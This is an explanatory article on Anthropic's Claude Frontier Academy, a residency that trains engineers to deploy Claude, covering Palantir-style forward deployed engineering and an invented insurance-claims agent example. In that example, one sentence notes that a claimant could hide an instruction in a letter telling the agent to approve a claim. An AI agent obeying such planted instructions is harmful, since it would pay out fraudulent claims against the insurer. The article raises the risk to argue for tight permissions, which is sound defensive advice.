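# Claude Frontier Academy: Anthropic's $100 million program to train engineers who put AI into companies

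## What Anthropic launched in October 2026

Claude Frontier Academy is a program in which Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI system Claude, trains other companies' engineers to put Claude to use. Anthropic launched it on 2 October 2026, committing $100 million and aiming to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027. The company calls them Frontier Deployed Engineers, a variation on the older title "forward deployed engineer". That title usually refers to an engineer who works inside the organisation that will use a system and adapts the system to that organisation's data, software and work.

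Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026), lists eight employers with engineers in the first cohorts. Accenture, Bain, Capgemini, Deloitte and McKinsey are consultancies or IT services firms that work for clients. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the American bank Morgan Stanley and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk use Claude in their own businesses. The list ends with "and others", so more employers may be taking part.

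The Academy so far consists of a residency, which Anthropic models on the training of doctors. An employer nominates an engineer, who takes a four-day course and then spends 12 weeks leading a real Claude project at work. *Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency* (Millward, 2026), an article in the technology trade magazine CRN, reported that the residency was in early access, with cohorts in San Francisco, New York and London. Residents who pass a final assessment earn a badge, and Anthropic expects to award the first badges in early 2027.

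Anthropic says it will "train" 10,000 engineers, but it is a little unclear whether that includes people who complete the 12 weeks and then fail. In *Anthropic Commits $100 Million To Train 10,000 AI Engineers*, published in India's Free Press Journal, Kanchwala wrote that the company aims to "certify" that many, which would exclude them. Anthropic's own wording is the better guide, but the company puts the title Frontier Deployed Engineer on the badge itself, which gives the stricter reading some support. It is also unclear where the number came from. When Millward (2026) asked Steve Corfield, Anthropic's global head of business development and partnerships, in *Anthropic’s Steve Corfield On Claude Frontier Academy, Adding 10,000 AI Engineers*, he talked about how rare the skills are and offered no calculation.

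### Anthropic, Claude and the step into production

Former members of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls it "primarily an enterprise company" in CRN's *Anthropic Pours $100 Million Into Claude Partner Network In Channel Push*. In February 2026 its sales were running at $14 billion a year, and more than 500 customers were each spending over $1 million a year. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at a price that valued the company at around $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO Caps A Breakout Year For Its Claude Partner Network* (Millward, 2026).

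Claude is a family of AI models that read and write text and computer code. The most powerful models suit long and difficult tasks, while smaller, cheaper ones handle simple requests quickly. A company can give its staff Claude as a chatbot, or its engineers can build Claude into the company's own software, often as an agent. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction. For example, a clerk might ask a chatbot how to correct an invoice and then make the correction, whereas an agent would find the error in the accounts, fix it and record the change.

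An agent that does this once, on sample invoices, in front of a manager, is still a trial. It is in production when it does real work for real users. Getting it there takes a lot of work. For instance, engineers have to connect the system to the company's data and get it through a security review. In an interview for *Anthropic’s Corfield On AI Skills, Partner Growth, Enterprise Adoption* (Millward, 2026), Tony Olzak, chief technology officer of the Californian IT services firm Trace3, spoke of "a million problems" between a prototype and production at scale. Trace3 is paid to solve such problems, so Olzak has every reason to stress them, but the residency also focuses on this work. Its stated purpose is to teach engineers to carry an idea for using Claude all the way to a system in production.

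Anthropic says it created the Academy because of a talent shortage. It wrote at the launch that every large company is racing to bring in AI, but that the people able to make it work inside a real business "have become the hardest talent to find". It added that a small group of very skilled people accounts for an outsized share of its customers' results. Anthropic is describing its own customers and gains when their projects succeed, so its claim of a shortage needs independent evidence.

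Another reason to train other companies' engineers instead of sending in Anthropic's is that, as Corfield told Millward, people inside an enterprise already know its systems, data and constraints. Anthropic also has a limited number of engineers to send. In CRN's *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion*, published five weeks before the launch, Corfield described the company as small by head count and said it meant to grow through its partners.

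### How the partner network led to the Academy

Those partners belong to the Claude Partner Network, a membership program for consultancies and IT services firms that deploy Claude for their clients. Anthropic launched it on 12 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic commits $100M to Claude Partner Network* (2026), and gave it an initial $100 million. Members received training materials and the sales guides that Anthropic's own staff use. They could also get help from Anthropic's engineers on live customer deals, and the company planned to make its partner team five times larger to provide that help. Anthropic released the first certification at the same time, a supervised exam for people who design systems that run on Claude.

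In June Anthropic began sorting the members into three tiers, Select, Preferred and Global Premier, according to the number of certified people on their staff, the customers they have brought into production and the success stories those customers have made public. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Gives Claude Partners New Hub, Services Tiers* reported that more than 40,000 firms had applied to join by then. Just over 10,000 consultants held a certification.

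A tier that depends on certified staff gives ambitious firms a reason to send people to the exams. In July, Anthropic added an exam for everyday users of Claude and a harder one for system designers, and the number of certified consultants reached 36,000. By the end of August it was about 75,000. Corfield told CRN that an event in Bengaluru, India, meant to certify 5,000 people, had a waiting list of 29,000, and that a forward deployed engineering program was coming. Anthropic launched Claude Academy, a website of online courses, in September, and the new program, named Claude Frontier Academy, on 2 October.

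On that day Anthropic also announced that it had issued more than 175,000 certifications to people at 46,000 companies. This is hard to compare with the August figures of about 85,000 certifications at nearly 2,000 partner companies. The average fell from more than 40 certifications per company to fewer than four, so Anthropic had probably started to count certificate holders well beyond the established partners. Certification had still become common. According to CRN's *Anthropic Targets Enterprise AI Growth With Services Partner Track, Outcome-Based Incentives*, EPAM Systems, a single American services firm, was on its way to more than 10,000 certified system designers. The Academy hopes to train that many people across all its employers.

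This helps to explain why Anthropic built the new program around a project at work rather than another exam. Corfield told Millward that nobody would become a Frontier Deployed Engineer just by taking a test, and was scornful of rival announcements that promise to train millions. Geoffroy Pajot, who runs AI partnerships at Capgemini, similarly said that clients don't ask about certification counts and want people who have solved real problems. Both were speaking in support of the launch. Still, the criticism is striking from the head of a partner program that had spent the summer publishing certification counts. In August, Corfield had also spoken of "millions of people" who would need training. The Academy's 10,000 can only be a small, selected part of that workforce.

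### Two commitments of $100 million

Anthropic has now announced $100 million twice in seven months, and the two sums are easy to confuse. The March money was for partners, and CRN reported that a significant portion would go directly to them for training, sales support, joint marketing and work on customers' systems. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Invests $100Mn in Claude Partner Network as SaaSpocalypse Fears Grip IT* described it as a commitment for 2026 that might grow. In August, Corfield told Millward that Anthropic was using the money for things such as proofs of concept, early working versions of customers' systems and a fund for investing in customer projects, but did not mention courses.

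The October money has a narrower purpose. "We're putting $100 million into the frontier residency," Corfield told Millward, and the residency takes engineers from customer companies as well as from partners. The October and March sums seem more likely to be separate commitments because they differ in purpose and timing, but no source shows or rules out an overlap. Training is one of the uses of the March money, so either sum could pay for a Deloitte or Accenture engineer's residency, and only a breakdown from Anthropic would show which one does.

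Neither sum is large for Anthropic. In its filings before the stock market listing, the company disclosed that it spent $2.7 billion in the first six months of 2026 on channel partners, the outside firms through which it reaches customers. The Academy's budget, which has to last until the end of 2027, is less than 4 percent of that.

### Programs with similar names

Anthropic runs several other programs that newcomers could confuse with Claude Frontier Academy. One is Claude Academy, the online platform from September, which had 27 courses and 426 lessons when Claude Frontier Academy launched in October. Millward reported that it had about 8 million visitors, but that figure measures traffic, not course completions.

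Basecamp, a short, immersive training, is closer to the residency. It uses the same curriculum as Anthropic's applied AI staff, who help customers build with Claude, and about 4,000 people have completed it. Residents also spend 12 weeks working on a real project after their classroom training, with Anthropic's engineers available to help.

Anthropic and the education nonprofit CodePath announced Claude Corps, a program for charities, on 11 June 2026. It has $150 million to pay 1,000 fellows for a year's work at nonprofits such as a food bank north of Houston. Michael Ellison, who heads CodePath, wrote in *Introducing Claude Corps* that the first 100 fellows were due to start on 19 October, within weeks of the Academy's start. Claude Corps has $150,000 for each fellow because it pays them for a year, while the Academy has $10,000 for each engineer, who already has a job.

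The boundary between the Academy and Claude Academy is the least clear of these. Corfield described Claude Frontier Academy to Millward as "the home for how the world will learn to work with Claude", and counted the online platforms and the certifications as parts of it. By that description, the Academy covers nearly everything Anthropic teaches. The launch announcement is much narrower. It deals with the training of Frontier Deployed Engineers, and the $100 million and the target of 10,000 apply to that training.

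Anthropic expects the Academy to grow beyond engineers. Millward reported plans to extend it to executives and to knowledge workers such as analysts and lawyers, but gave no dates or numbers for either group. The plan follows from Anthropic's view that companies once used AI to speed up their existing processes but can now redesign those processes around it. An engineer can build the system for a redesign but rarely has the authority to order one. Corfield assigned the $100 million to the residency, so courses for executives would presumably need a separate budget.

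## What a forward deployed engineer does

A forward deployed engineer adapts a system to the organisation that will use it, writes production code there, and is responsible for whether the system works. Exponent's careers guide, *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026), defines the role more narrowly, saying that the engineer "embeds directly with a customer" and so must come from outside the organisation. In the talk *Forward Deployed Engineering 101*, Bai (2026), an Anthropic engineer who used to work at Palantir, described the role simply as "customer-facing software engineer". Requiring the engineer to be an outsider would exclude the many Academy residents who will build systems for their own employers.

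### From Palantir to the AI companies

Palantir, an American company whose software combines and analyses large organisations' data, made the title "forward deployed engineer" well known. The company began in the early 2000s with government customers. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar*, Sankar recalled that its first product assumed customers had already brought their data together, but the data was "a complete mess" and someone had to sort it out before the software was useful.

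Meurer (2026), in *The Dirty Secret of Forward Deployed Engineering*, described how the job grew. Around 2008 it mostly meant keeping the software running, even if an engineer had to come in at two in the morning because someone had unplugged a machine. By 2012 the engineers were also connecting data from 20 places, and by 2016 they were building applications on top of it. Around 2020 they began teaching customers to do the work themselves. Meurer, who worked at Palantir from 2016 to 2021, treats the dates as approximate.

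The work may have existed before the job title. Hollands (2026) wrote in *Forward-deployed Job Titles* that Palantir introduced the title in 2011 for its solutions and integration engineers, whose jobs had little prestige. Palantir also called them "Deltas", like the US Army's Delta Force. According to Salesforce, Palantir had more Deltas than software engineers until 2016.

*Reflections on Palantir*, an essay by an engineer who spent eight years at the company, describes the work. The author moved to Toulouse for a year and spent four days a week in an Airbus factory, where the chief executive's biggest problem was building the A350 airliner faster. The team put work orders, missing parts and quality problems into one application, where workers could also look up how colleagues had dealt with earlier faults. The author, who owns Palantir shares, says the software helped to quadruple the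 pace of production. Ted Mabrey, who runs Palantir's commercial business, told Stratechery the increase was 33 percent for 2017. The figures may cover different periods, but the gap between them is a reason to treat both with caution.

At Airbus and elsewhere, the forward deployed engineers wrote quick, rough code that solved one customer's problem. Product engineers at Palantir then turned the useful parts into software for all customers. This was Palantir's answer to sceptics who called it a consultancy in disguise, and its finances partly support that answer. According to the essay, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivery, was 80 percent in 2023, compared with 32 percent for Accenture. Bai makes a similar distinction, describing a firm that builds every customer's application from scratch as a development shop whose engineers could have to learn 55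 separate codebases.

According to Bai, a company needs forward deployed engineers when it sells a technically complicated product to buyers who are not technical. This helps explain why AI companies hired them, since AI models can do many things but few buyers know how to set them up. In February 2026, Hu's Reuters newsletter *The secret weapon in enterprise AI* described both OpenAI and Anthropic as hiring for the role. By September, Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*, had added Microsoft, Meta and Google.

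### How the job differs from four others

Titles vary widely between companies, but most of these jobs can be told apart by who employs the person, what they are responsible for, and whether they write production code.

| Job | Usual employer | Answers for | Writes production code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward deployed engineer | The product's maker, or a consultancy | Whether the system works for its users | Yes |
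| Management consultant | A consultancy | The advice | Rarely |
| Sales engineer | The product's maker | The technical side of a sale | Rarely; builds demonstrations |
| Solutions architect | The product's maker, or a consultancy | The design | Rarely; the customer's engineers build |
| In-house software engineer | The organisation that uses the system | The software assigned to them | Yes |

Even employers confuse these jobs. Tiffany Siu, a recruiter interviewed for First Round Review's *So You Want to Hire a Forward Deployed Engineer*, asks founders how they would measure a new hire's success. If they talk about deals closed or demonstrations given, they probably want someone closer to sales. Anthropic hires for both building and advising. One of its job adverts is for forward deployed engineers who build production applications inside customers' systems, and another is for a "specialist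 technical advisor" who helps customers' own engineers with design and testing.

Forward deployed engineers work in their clients' offices, as consultants have long done. The work now demands much stronger technical skills, according to IT之家's *Anthropic拟斥资1亿美元培训万名工程师，破解企业AI落地“人才荒”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Academy.

A forward deployed engineer is hardest to tell apart from an in-house software engineer, because both write production code. The main difference is that a forward deployed engineer has to find out what is worth building, while an in-house engineer often receives a description of what to build. In its job advert, Palantir says it expects its engineers to take a project from the first conversation with the customer to the finished product, and to stay close to the customer "until the problem is theirs".

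### An invented example: sorting insurance claims

Suppose a home insurer wants an agent to sort its claims. The insurer and the numbers are invented, but the steps are typical. IT之家 reports that residents practise on a simulated project that also runs from choosing a use for Claude to the handover. The insurer receives 1,000 claims a day. Staff read each one and send it to the team for quick payments, the team for ordinary claims or the specialists in injuries and fraud.

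The head of claims asks for an agent that "handles claims", which is too vague to build. The engineer spends three days beside the sorting staff and learns that 150 claims a day go to the wrong team first and wait there for about four days. The engineer proposes an agent that only sorts claims and leaves every payment decision to people. The agent will count as a success if clearly more than 85 percent of claims reach the right team first time. An engineer who never watched the staff might have built a tool that summarises claims, which the staff might well have liked but which would not have shortened the four-day wait.

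Next, the agent needs data. The claim forms, policies and photographs sit in three systems, one of which identifies people by customer number and another by policy number. A customer with two houses has two policies, so an engineer who joins the records carelessly will have the agent read the wrong one. The people who control the data can be a bigger obstacle, and an engineer who can't negotiate with them may never get to build anything. *Reflections on Palantir* describes paid pilots of 8 to 12 weeks in which the team spent nearly all its time getting access to data, then scrambled in the final week to have something to show.

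When setting permissions, the engineer lets the agent read claims and policies but change only one field, the name of the team. Giving it an administrator's account would be quicker and would look the same in a demonstration, but the agent would then have the power to pay claims. A claimant could hide in a letter an instruction to approve the claim, and the agent might obey it. If the agent has too little access and can only display its suggestion, staff have to retype it and will probably stop bothering. Meurer drew a similar lesson from Palantir's dashboards, which became less useful over time if people could not use them to change the underlying data.

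The engineer then tests the agent on 2,000 past claims, checking whether it picks the team that finally settled each one. The test doesn't use the team that first received the claim, because 15 percent of those choices were wrong. The agent gets 1,860 right, or 93 percent, compared with 85 percent for the staff. A more experienced engineer also looks at the errors by type, a step someone new to agents might skip, and finds that the agent sent 12 of the 40 injury claims to quick payment. These mistakes are much worse than sending a broken window claim to the wrong team, so the engineer has a person read every claim that mentions an injury, and repeats the test on a fresh set of claims.

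During its review, the insurer's security team asks which customer data leaves the company, how long Anthropic keeps it, who can read the logs and how to switch the agent off. An engineer who hasn't considered these questions before the review may have to rebuild the system. Palantir accepts applicants who have worked for only six months, but it requires experience with access controls, permissions and privacy.

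The agent now gets a four-week trial in one region, where it suggests a team for each claim and staff confirm or change the suggestion. They accept 99 percent of the suggestions, but the agent was right about only 93 percent of past claims, so the staff are probably letting mistakes through. The engineer sits with them again and sees that on busy mornings they click "accept" without reading. For a sample of claims, the engineer has them choose a team before they see the agent's choice, so that the insurer doesn't mistake the acceptance rate for accuracy.

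Training the staff takes a different skill. The engineer has to teach them when to overrule the agent and how to report a mistake. Some will suspect that the agent is there to replace them, and if the engineer avoids the subject or explains it badly, they may go back to sorting by hand even though the system works.

The last step is the handover, in which the engineer gives a named person at the insurer the system, the test claims and written instructions for changing it. If only the engineer understands the system, nobody at the insurer can fix it when the company starts selling pet insurance and the agent sends vets' bills to the injury specialists. Bai recommends putting several engineers on a project for a similar reason, so that the others can support it when one is on holiday. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told Hu that the aim is to guide customers until they can manage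 alone.

### The traits Anthropic wants and the word "Frontier"

Two Anthropic executives described their ideal engineer to Business Insider, according to IT之家's *Anthropic斥资1亿美元培养前沿部署工程师，聚焦五大人才特质* (2026). Shambhavi, who heads strategy and operations for Anthropic's partnerships, listed problem solving, communication, strong engineering and experience with agents, and Corfield added curiosity.

Shambhavi particularly emphasized communication, because a company that redesigns a whole process needs someone who works well with the people in it. Palantir took a similar view and sent new employees a copy of *Impro*, a book about improvised theatre that explains how people signal high and low status. *Reflections on Palantir* argues that engineers who missed such signals were unlikely to get access to a customer's data. Curiosity is the vaguest of the five, though it would keep the engineer beside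 the insurer's staff for three days. Corfield argued for it by saying that everyone at Anthropic talks about it, which is weak evidence that it makes a good engineer.

Palantir and Anthropic differ more on how much experience they want. Shilpa Balaji, who led recruiting of forward deployed engineers at Palantir, told First Round Review that most of them were recent graduates. Palantir counted more than ten years at a big technology company against a candidate, because such people tended to be set in their ways. Anthropic wants senior engineers. This may be because a graduate at Palantir joined a small team supported by product engineers, while a resident has to lead a project and needs some standing with colleagues.

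Anthropic's choice of "Frontier" over "forward" is harder to explain. IT之家 noted the difference but didn't explain it. Corfield came closest to a reason when he told Millward that these engineers combine technical and business understanding with a drive to "take the frontier technology and do something transformational". In AI, "frontier" usually refers to the most advanced models. "Forward" describes where an engineer goes, so it is a poor fit for someone who stays at their own company.

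Marketing is probably part of the reason too. Hollands argues that naming the job gave Palantir a lasting advantage in recruitment, and advises other companies to coin their own titles. Anthropic's version keeps the familiar initials, FDE, and gives the company a title to put on its badge. The work seems to be much the same. Anthropic wrote of "our forward-deployed motion" in an advert for its own engineers.

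### Who counts as a forward deployed engineer

It seems reasonable to count an engineer who works only within the bank that employs them as forward deployed, although Exponent's definition would exclude them because there is no outside customer. An engineer who finds a problem in the bank's loan department, builds the system there and is responsible for the result is doing the same work as an outsider would. There is a precedent at Airbus, where Meurer says a project with Palantir enabled thousands of Airbus engineers to do forward deployed work on Palantir's software, though Meurer gives no measured result.

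Palantir's engineers also brought what they learned back to the people who built the product, a part of the job that is missing at the bank. Sankar told Stratechery that Palantir had a strong reason to make its software quicker to install because it paid for installation itself. The bank's engineer can send Anthropic suggestions, but works for the bank and has no say in what Anthropic builds.

A forward deployed engineer writes code, so a consultant who only designs systems is not one. Palantir has a separate job for someone who concentrates on the customer's goals and staff while the engineer, or "Delta", does the technical work. According to Oxagile, that job is called deployment strategist, or "Echo". Usage is loose, and a16z's *The Palantirization of Everything* counts both Deltas and Echoes as forward deployed engineers. But if the title covers people who build nothing, employers can't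 tell from it whether a candidate can get a system into production. A consultant who builds software can be a forward deployed engineer. Deloitte's job advert *Palantir Forward Deployed Engineer* asks for someone who builds working software alongside the client's staff.

The engineer whose agents write all the code is a more serious test, because engineers increasingly work this way. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Human attention was the main limit on what the agents could achieve. Managers had also begun to hire more for judgment and autonomy, and less for implementation skill. If forward deployed engineers had to type their own code, the job would be disappearing at Anthropic, the company that teaches it.

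A better test is whether the engineer can tell good code from bad and is responsible for the code once it is in production. At the insurer, an agent could take only minutes to write the program that joins the records, but someone would still have to notice that a customer with two houses has two policies. The consultant could also pass this test by directing a coding agent, but only with enough engineering knowledge to catch its mistakes. Meurer already sees the roles overlapping. Coding agents let forward deployed engineers build complete products, while at Sierra, the AI company where Meurer now works, product engineers are spending more time with clients.

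## How the residency works, from nomination to final assessment

Engineers can't sign themselves up for the residency. Their employer has to contact its account team or partner manager at Anthropic and, if eligible, can nominate someone, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude砸1亿美元办培训班，你的第一张AI文凭要来了？*, a Chinese news article that draws on the program's official page. Shambhavi told Millward that small specialist consultancies are welcome as well as the global firms, though a small company that has never dealt with an Anthropic salesperson may not know whom to ask.

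### Nomination and selection

Anthropic wants senior software engineers who still write code, and it interviews nominees before choosing. Millward's article names only four of the selection criteria: a grasp of engineering fundamentals, communication skills, experience building with large language models (the kind of AI model Claude is) and experience helping other people adopt AI. Corfield told Millward that nominees must also already understand business as well as technology.

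They don't need to have built an agent before, even though Shambhavi counts experience with agents among the traits of a good Frontier Deployed Engineer. Anthropic probably selects for the traits that take years to acquire and teaches agent-building because it can be learned faster. An engineer who has built a document search on a language model already knows to test for wrong answers that sound confident, so learning to give a model tools and permissions is a smaller step than it would be for a beginner.

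Such careful selection will make the residency's results hard to interpret. If an employer sends its best engineer and the project succeeds, it might well have succeeded without the training. The fairest test would be to compare residents with equally good nominees who didn't get a place, ideally with places assigned by lottery. Anthropic has not announced such a comparison.

Each nominee must also come with a named Claude project to lead afterwards. Shambhavi told Millward that, while designing the program, Anthropic kept hearing that applying Claude to actual work "is what makes this real". The rule also helps by making the employer decide in advance what the engineer will do after the course.

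But an employer that names the project in advance has already partly decided what is worth building. This matters less if the description is loose, since a request as vague as the invented insurer's would leave the engineer plenty to work out. The rule may also favour safe projects, because an employer that wants its engineer to pass has reason to choose a project that already has a budget and a willing department.

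The rule is less clear for consultancies. Millward writes that residents lead projects at their own organisations, but Ram Ramalingam, who leads software and platform engineering at Accenture, said in the same article that Accenture's forward deployed engineers work inside clients' operations. If a resident's project belongs to a client, the client has to agree to let someone still in training lead it.

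### Four days in a simulated company

The course is in person, and the early cohorts are in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic's engineers teach it with licensed instructors, presumably people from outside the company whom Anthropic has approved. 华尔街见闻 reports that the classes are small and mix engineers from different companies.

For the first three days, the engineers build a Claude system for a simulated company, from its initial request through a security review to the handover. They practise choosing a problem worth solving, building with the company's data and software, and teaching its staff to use the result. Because the company is simulated, engineers from Accenture and Deloitte can work side by side without revealing anything about their clients.

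On the fourth day, engineers get a new scenario and a graded practical. Ramalingam praised this design because it assesses them on a whole simulated deployment rather than on separate technical skills. Those who pass become residents. Millward calls the status "Claude FDE Resident", while Kanchwala and 华尔街见闻 call it a "Claude Resident Engineer" badge. An engineer can earn it in four days, so employers who see it on a CV shouldn't confuse it with the badge that comes after the 12 weeks.

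Changing the scenario matters because an engineer could otherwise pass by repeating the steps of the previous three days. A harder problem for the examiners is separating the engineer's ability from Claude's. Anthropic has had this problem in its own hiring, according to 华尔街见闻. It used to give applicants a program to speed up and let them use AI. Then Claude Opus 4.5, with some human prompting, came close to the best result any applicant had achieved in two hours. If Anthropic had raised the pass mark, an applicant's best strategy might have been to let the model do the work. The test's designer instead gave applicants stranger instructions and constraints, and left them to build their own debugging tools.

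The practical could have the same weakness, since the engineers are there to build with Claude. A scenario that states the problem clearly would mostly test whether they can pass the description on to Claude. Giving them a vague request, or records that don't match, and then asking why they built the system as they did would reveal more.

The four days give the engineers only about 24 working hours before the practical, assuming eight-hour days. That is probably enough to learn the order of the work and some good habits, such as testing an agent on past cases and limiting what it can change. An experienced instructor can also point out within minutes a mistake that an engineer working alone might take weeks to find.

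The course can't reproduce problems that take weeks to appear, such as the insurer's staff accepting suggestions without reading them. The manager who won't release data is also hard to simulate, because an instructor playing the part has no real reason to refuse and will have to give in before the exercise ends.

Engineers may also finish the simulated system without learning much. 华尔街见闻 describes an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2026, in which 52 mostly junior developers had to learn Trio, an unfamiliar Python programming library. One group could use AI help and the other wrote the code by hand. In a quiz right afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group was slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

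The gap might be much smaller for residents, because they are senior engineers and are learning to deploy a system rather than use a library. The experiment is still relevant to engineers whose agents write the code. Participants who asked the AI to explain its answers tended to do better in the quiz, so instructors could require everyone on the course to do this.

### Twelve weeks on a real project

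Residents then go back to work and lead the project their employer named. They have to build on the company's real data and get the system through its security review. Anthropic's engineers support them, though accounts of that support differ slightly. Millward calls it "cohort-based", which suggests group sessions. IT之家, relaying Business Insider's interview, reports continuous guidance from Anthropic mentors. According to 华尔街见闻, residents can ask Anthropic's engineers for help with problems and exchange experience with others in their cohort.

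Twelve weeks is tight even for a modest system. The insurer's engineer spent three days watching staff and four weeks on a trial. On that schedule, a resident would have about seven weeks left to get the data, build the agent, test it, pass the security review, train the staff and hand everything over. In Palantir's pilots, which were about as long, getting access to data took nearly all the time.

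Residents have some advantages over Palantir's engineers. They already work for the company, so they may have had access to some of the data for years. Because the employer names the project in advance, they can also request the rest before the course begins. Even so, a security review at a large bank could easily take longer than the residency, and Anthropic hasn't made clear whether a system must be in production for its engineer to pass.

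The 12 weeks end with a final assessment, which Anthropic was still refining in October. An engineer who finished the course in the first full week of October would complete the project around New Year, which fits Anthropic's plan to award the first badges in early 2027.

### The comparison with medicine

Anthropic compares the residency to the training of doctors. Kanchwala explains that both doctors and the academy's residents learn from practitioners, work on real cases and must pass an assessment before they work independently. The order is similar, with simulation before real work, and in both cases the learner is an employee doing useful work, but the details differ a great deal.

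The most obvious difference from a medical residency is length. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which sets the standards for medical residencies in the United States, requires 36 months of training in internal medicine and 84 months in neurosurgery. Even the internal medicine requirement is 13 times as long as Anthropic's 12-week residency. The comparison isn't quite fair to Anthropic, because new medical residents have just left medical school, whereas its nominees are already senior in their profession. But in 12 weeks, the residency has to add to what engineers can already do, since it can't turn someone into an engineer the way a medical residency turns someone into a doctor.

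Despite the shared name, supervision works differently here than in a medical residency. A senior doctor is responsible for a medical resident's patients, can examine them and can overrule the resident's decisions. An Anthropic engineer can advise a resident at Morgan Stanley but has no authority over the bank's systems and may not be allowed to see its data. The resident's own managers and security team can stop a bad deployment, but they may know less about agents than the resident does.

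Medical residents gain responsibility in steps. They might first carry out a procedure with a senior doctor in the room, then with one nearby, and later supervise junior colleagues. Anthropic's program has one big step, from the simulated company to leading a real project. Employers could add smaller ones. A bank might let an AI agent read data in the first month, make suggestions in the second, and change records only after that. This would be sensible, but the residency doesn't require it.

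Anthropic designs the training, sets the assessment and sells the product, whereas in the United States, specialty boards examine doctors separately from the hospitals that trained them. Doctors there also need a licence to practise, but Anthropic's title gives engineers no special legal right, since anyone whose employer allows it can deploy Claude.

A closer comparison is an experienced surgeon learning to operate with a robot. The surgeon takes a short course, practises on a simulator and then performs the first few real operations while a colleague who knows the robot watches. This is a reasonable way to teach a surgeon to use a new tool, though it wouldn't be enough to train a new surgeon. The residency looks much the same, except that it has no experienced colleague in the room.

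### Whether training carries over to the job

Many courses fail because people return to work and carry on as before. Psychologists who study training call using new skills on the job "transfer". Research on training in general is fairly encouraging. In *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (2003), Arthur, Bennett and colleagues combined the results of many earlier studies. Across 122 results covering 15,627 people, training improved behaviour at work by an average of 0.62 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average trained person would do better than about 73 percent of untrained people.

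That average covers very different kinds of training, none involving AI agents, so it can't predict how well the residency will work. It does show that employers needn't assume courses are a waste of time.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Behavior Modeling Training* (Taylor, Russ-Eft and Chan, 2005) covers training closer to the four-day course, in which people watch someone demonstrate a skill and then practise it themselves. Across 117 studies, the training had larger effects on what people learned than on what they did at work. A good result in the graded practical would therefore be weak evidence that an engineer will do well back at the bank.

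The same review found that training carried over better when trainees practised on their own scenarios and set goals, when their managers were also trained, and when the workplace rewarded them for using the new skills. The residency does well on most of these. Residents bring a project from their own company, which gives them a goal and an immediate use for what they learn, and the badge rewards them for completing it.

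The program does not yet train residents' managers. Anthropic plans courses for executives, but for now a resident may return to a manager who has never seen an agent fail and wants the system deployed within days. Blume, Ford and colleagues (2010), in *Transfer of Training*, found that a supportive workplace mattered more for open-ended skills such as leadership than for fixed ones such as operating software. Deploying an agent involves both, but the parts Anthropic emphasises, such as choosing the problem and winning over colleagues, are open-ended. An employer could help by giving the resident's manager a day's training and the resident fewer other duties.

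Training often fails because people don't use what they learned. The project addresses this well, because residents have to use it during the 12 weeks. It is less clear whether a resident who becomes very good at claims in that time could complete a second project in another department, with no Anthropic engineer to call.

### What Anthropic has not published

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published what employers pay for a place, or whether they pay at all. The employer gives up a senior engineer for four days and much of that person's time for the next 12 weeks, which could easily cost more than the course.

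Anthropic has not published pass rates either. None can exist yet for the final assessment, but the first cohorts have taken the practical, so Anthropic must know how many passed. A high rate could mean that the practical is easy or that Anthropic chose the nominees well, and we would need the number of rejected nominees to tell which. It is also unclear whether an engineer who fails can try again.

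The residency's quality depends most on cohort size and hours of mentoring. A "small" cohort could mean eight people or thirty. An hour of an engineer's attention each week would come to 12 hours over the project, and if residents share that hour with their cohort, each may get only a few minutes at a time. Anthropic gives more detail about a separate program with a similar name, the Anthropic Residency, which brings senior people from other technical fields into AI safety research. It promises each participant a mentor with regular one-on-one guidance, and specifies the length of the placements (six weeks to six months) and the pay (equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year).

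Anthropic also hasn't explained what happens if an employer cancels the project. Companies cancel projects for many reasons unrelated to the engineer, such as a budget cut or a new department head. Anthropic could let the resident switch to another project, join a later cohort or take the final assessment on the unfinished work. If it does none of these, a good engineer could miss the badge because, for example, an insurer stopped selling home insurance in week nine.

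## What the badge certifies

"Certified" can mean four things. A record of attendance shows that someone completed a course, but not that they learned anything. A passed exam shows that they could answer a set of questions on a particular day. For a judgement of performance, an assessor reviews the person's real work and decides whether it was good enough. A licence, such as a doctor's, is legal permission to practise.

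None of Anthropic's credentials is a licence, and most are awarded for passing an exam. Engineers must lead a real project for 12 weeks before they can earn the badge, but whether it certifies their performance on that project depends on the final assessment. If the assessors examine the project, employers will learn how the engineer did on a real job. If they instead set questions about another invented company, the badge will certify only an exam result.

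Anthropic says it trains these engineers to "the same standard of skills" as its own. It hasn't published that standard, so employers can't yet check the claim. Anthropic could test it by having some of its own engineers take the final assessment and comparing the results.

Anthropic also issues a digital badge to everyone who passes one of its exams. Partners can earn another, the *Claude Partner Badge*, through a series of courses on the coding agent Claude Code that ends in a 34-question test. Because the word "badge" alone is ambiguous, employers reading a CV should look for the full title, Claude Frontier Deployed Engineer.

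### Anthropic's exams

The first exam, in March 2026, was Claude Certified Architect – Foundations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Certified Architect*, a guide for candidates, it cost $99, allowed one attempt and had a pass mark of 720 out of 1,000. ProctorFree supervised it. Anthropic expected candidates to have already built things with Claude, and suggested that they first score more than 900 on a practice exam.

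Anthropic added three exams in July, bringing its total to four. *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* (Anthropic, 2026) matches the four exams to different jobs.

| Certification | Intended for | Full price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Certified Associate – Foundations | Anyone who uses Claude on a project | $99 |
| Claude Certified Developer – Foundations | Engineers who build applications with Claude | $125 |
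| Claude Certified Architect – Foundations | People who design agent systems | $125 |
| Claude Certified Architect – Professional | People who design and govern systems for large companies | $175 |

A fifth, Claude Certified Developer – Professional, was due by the end of 2026.

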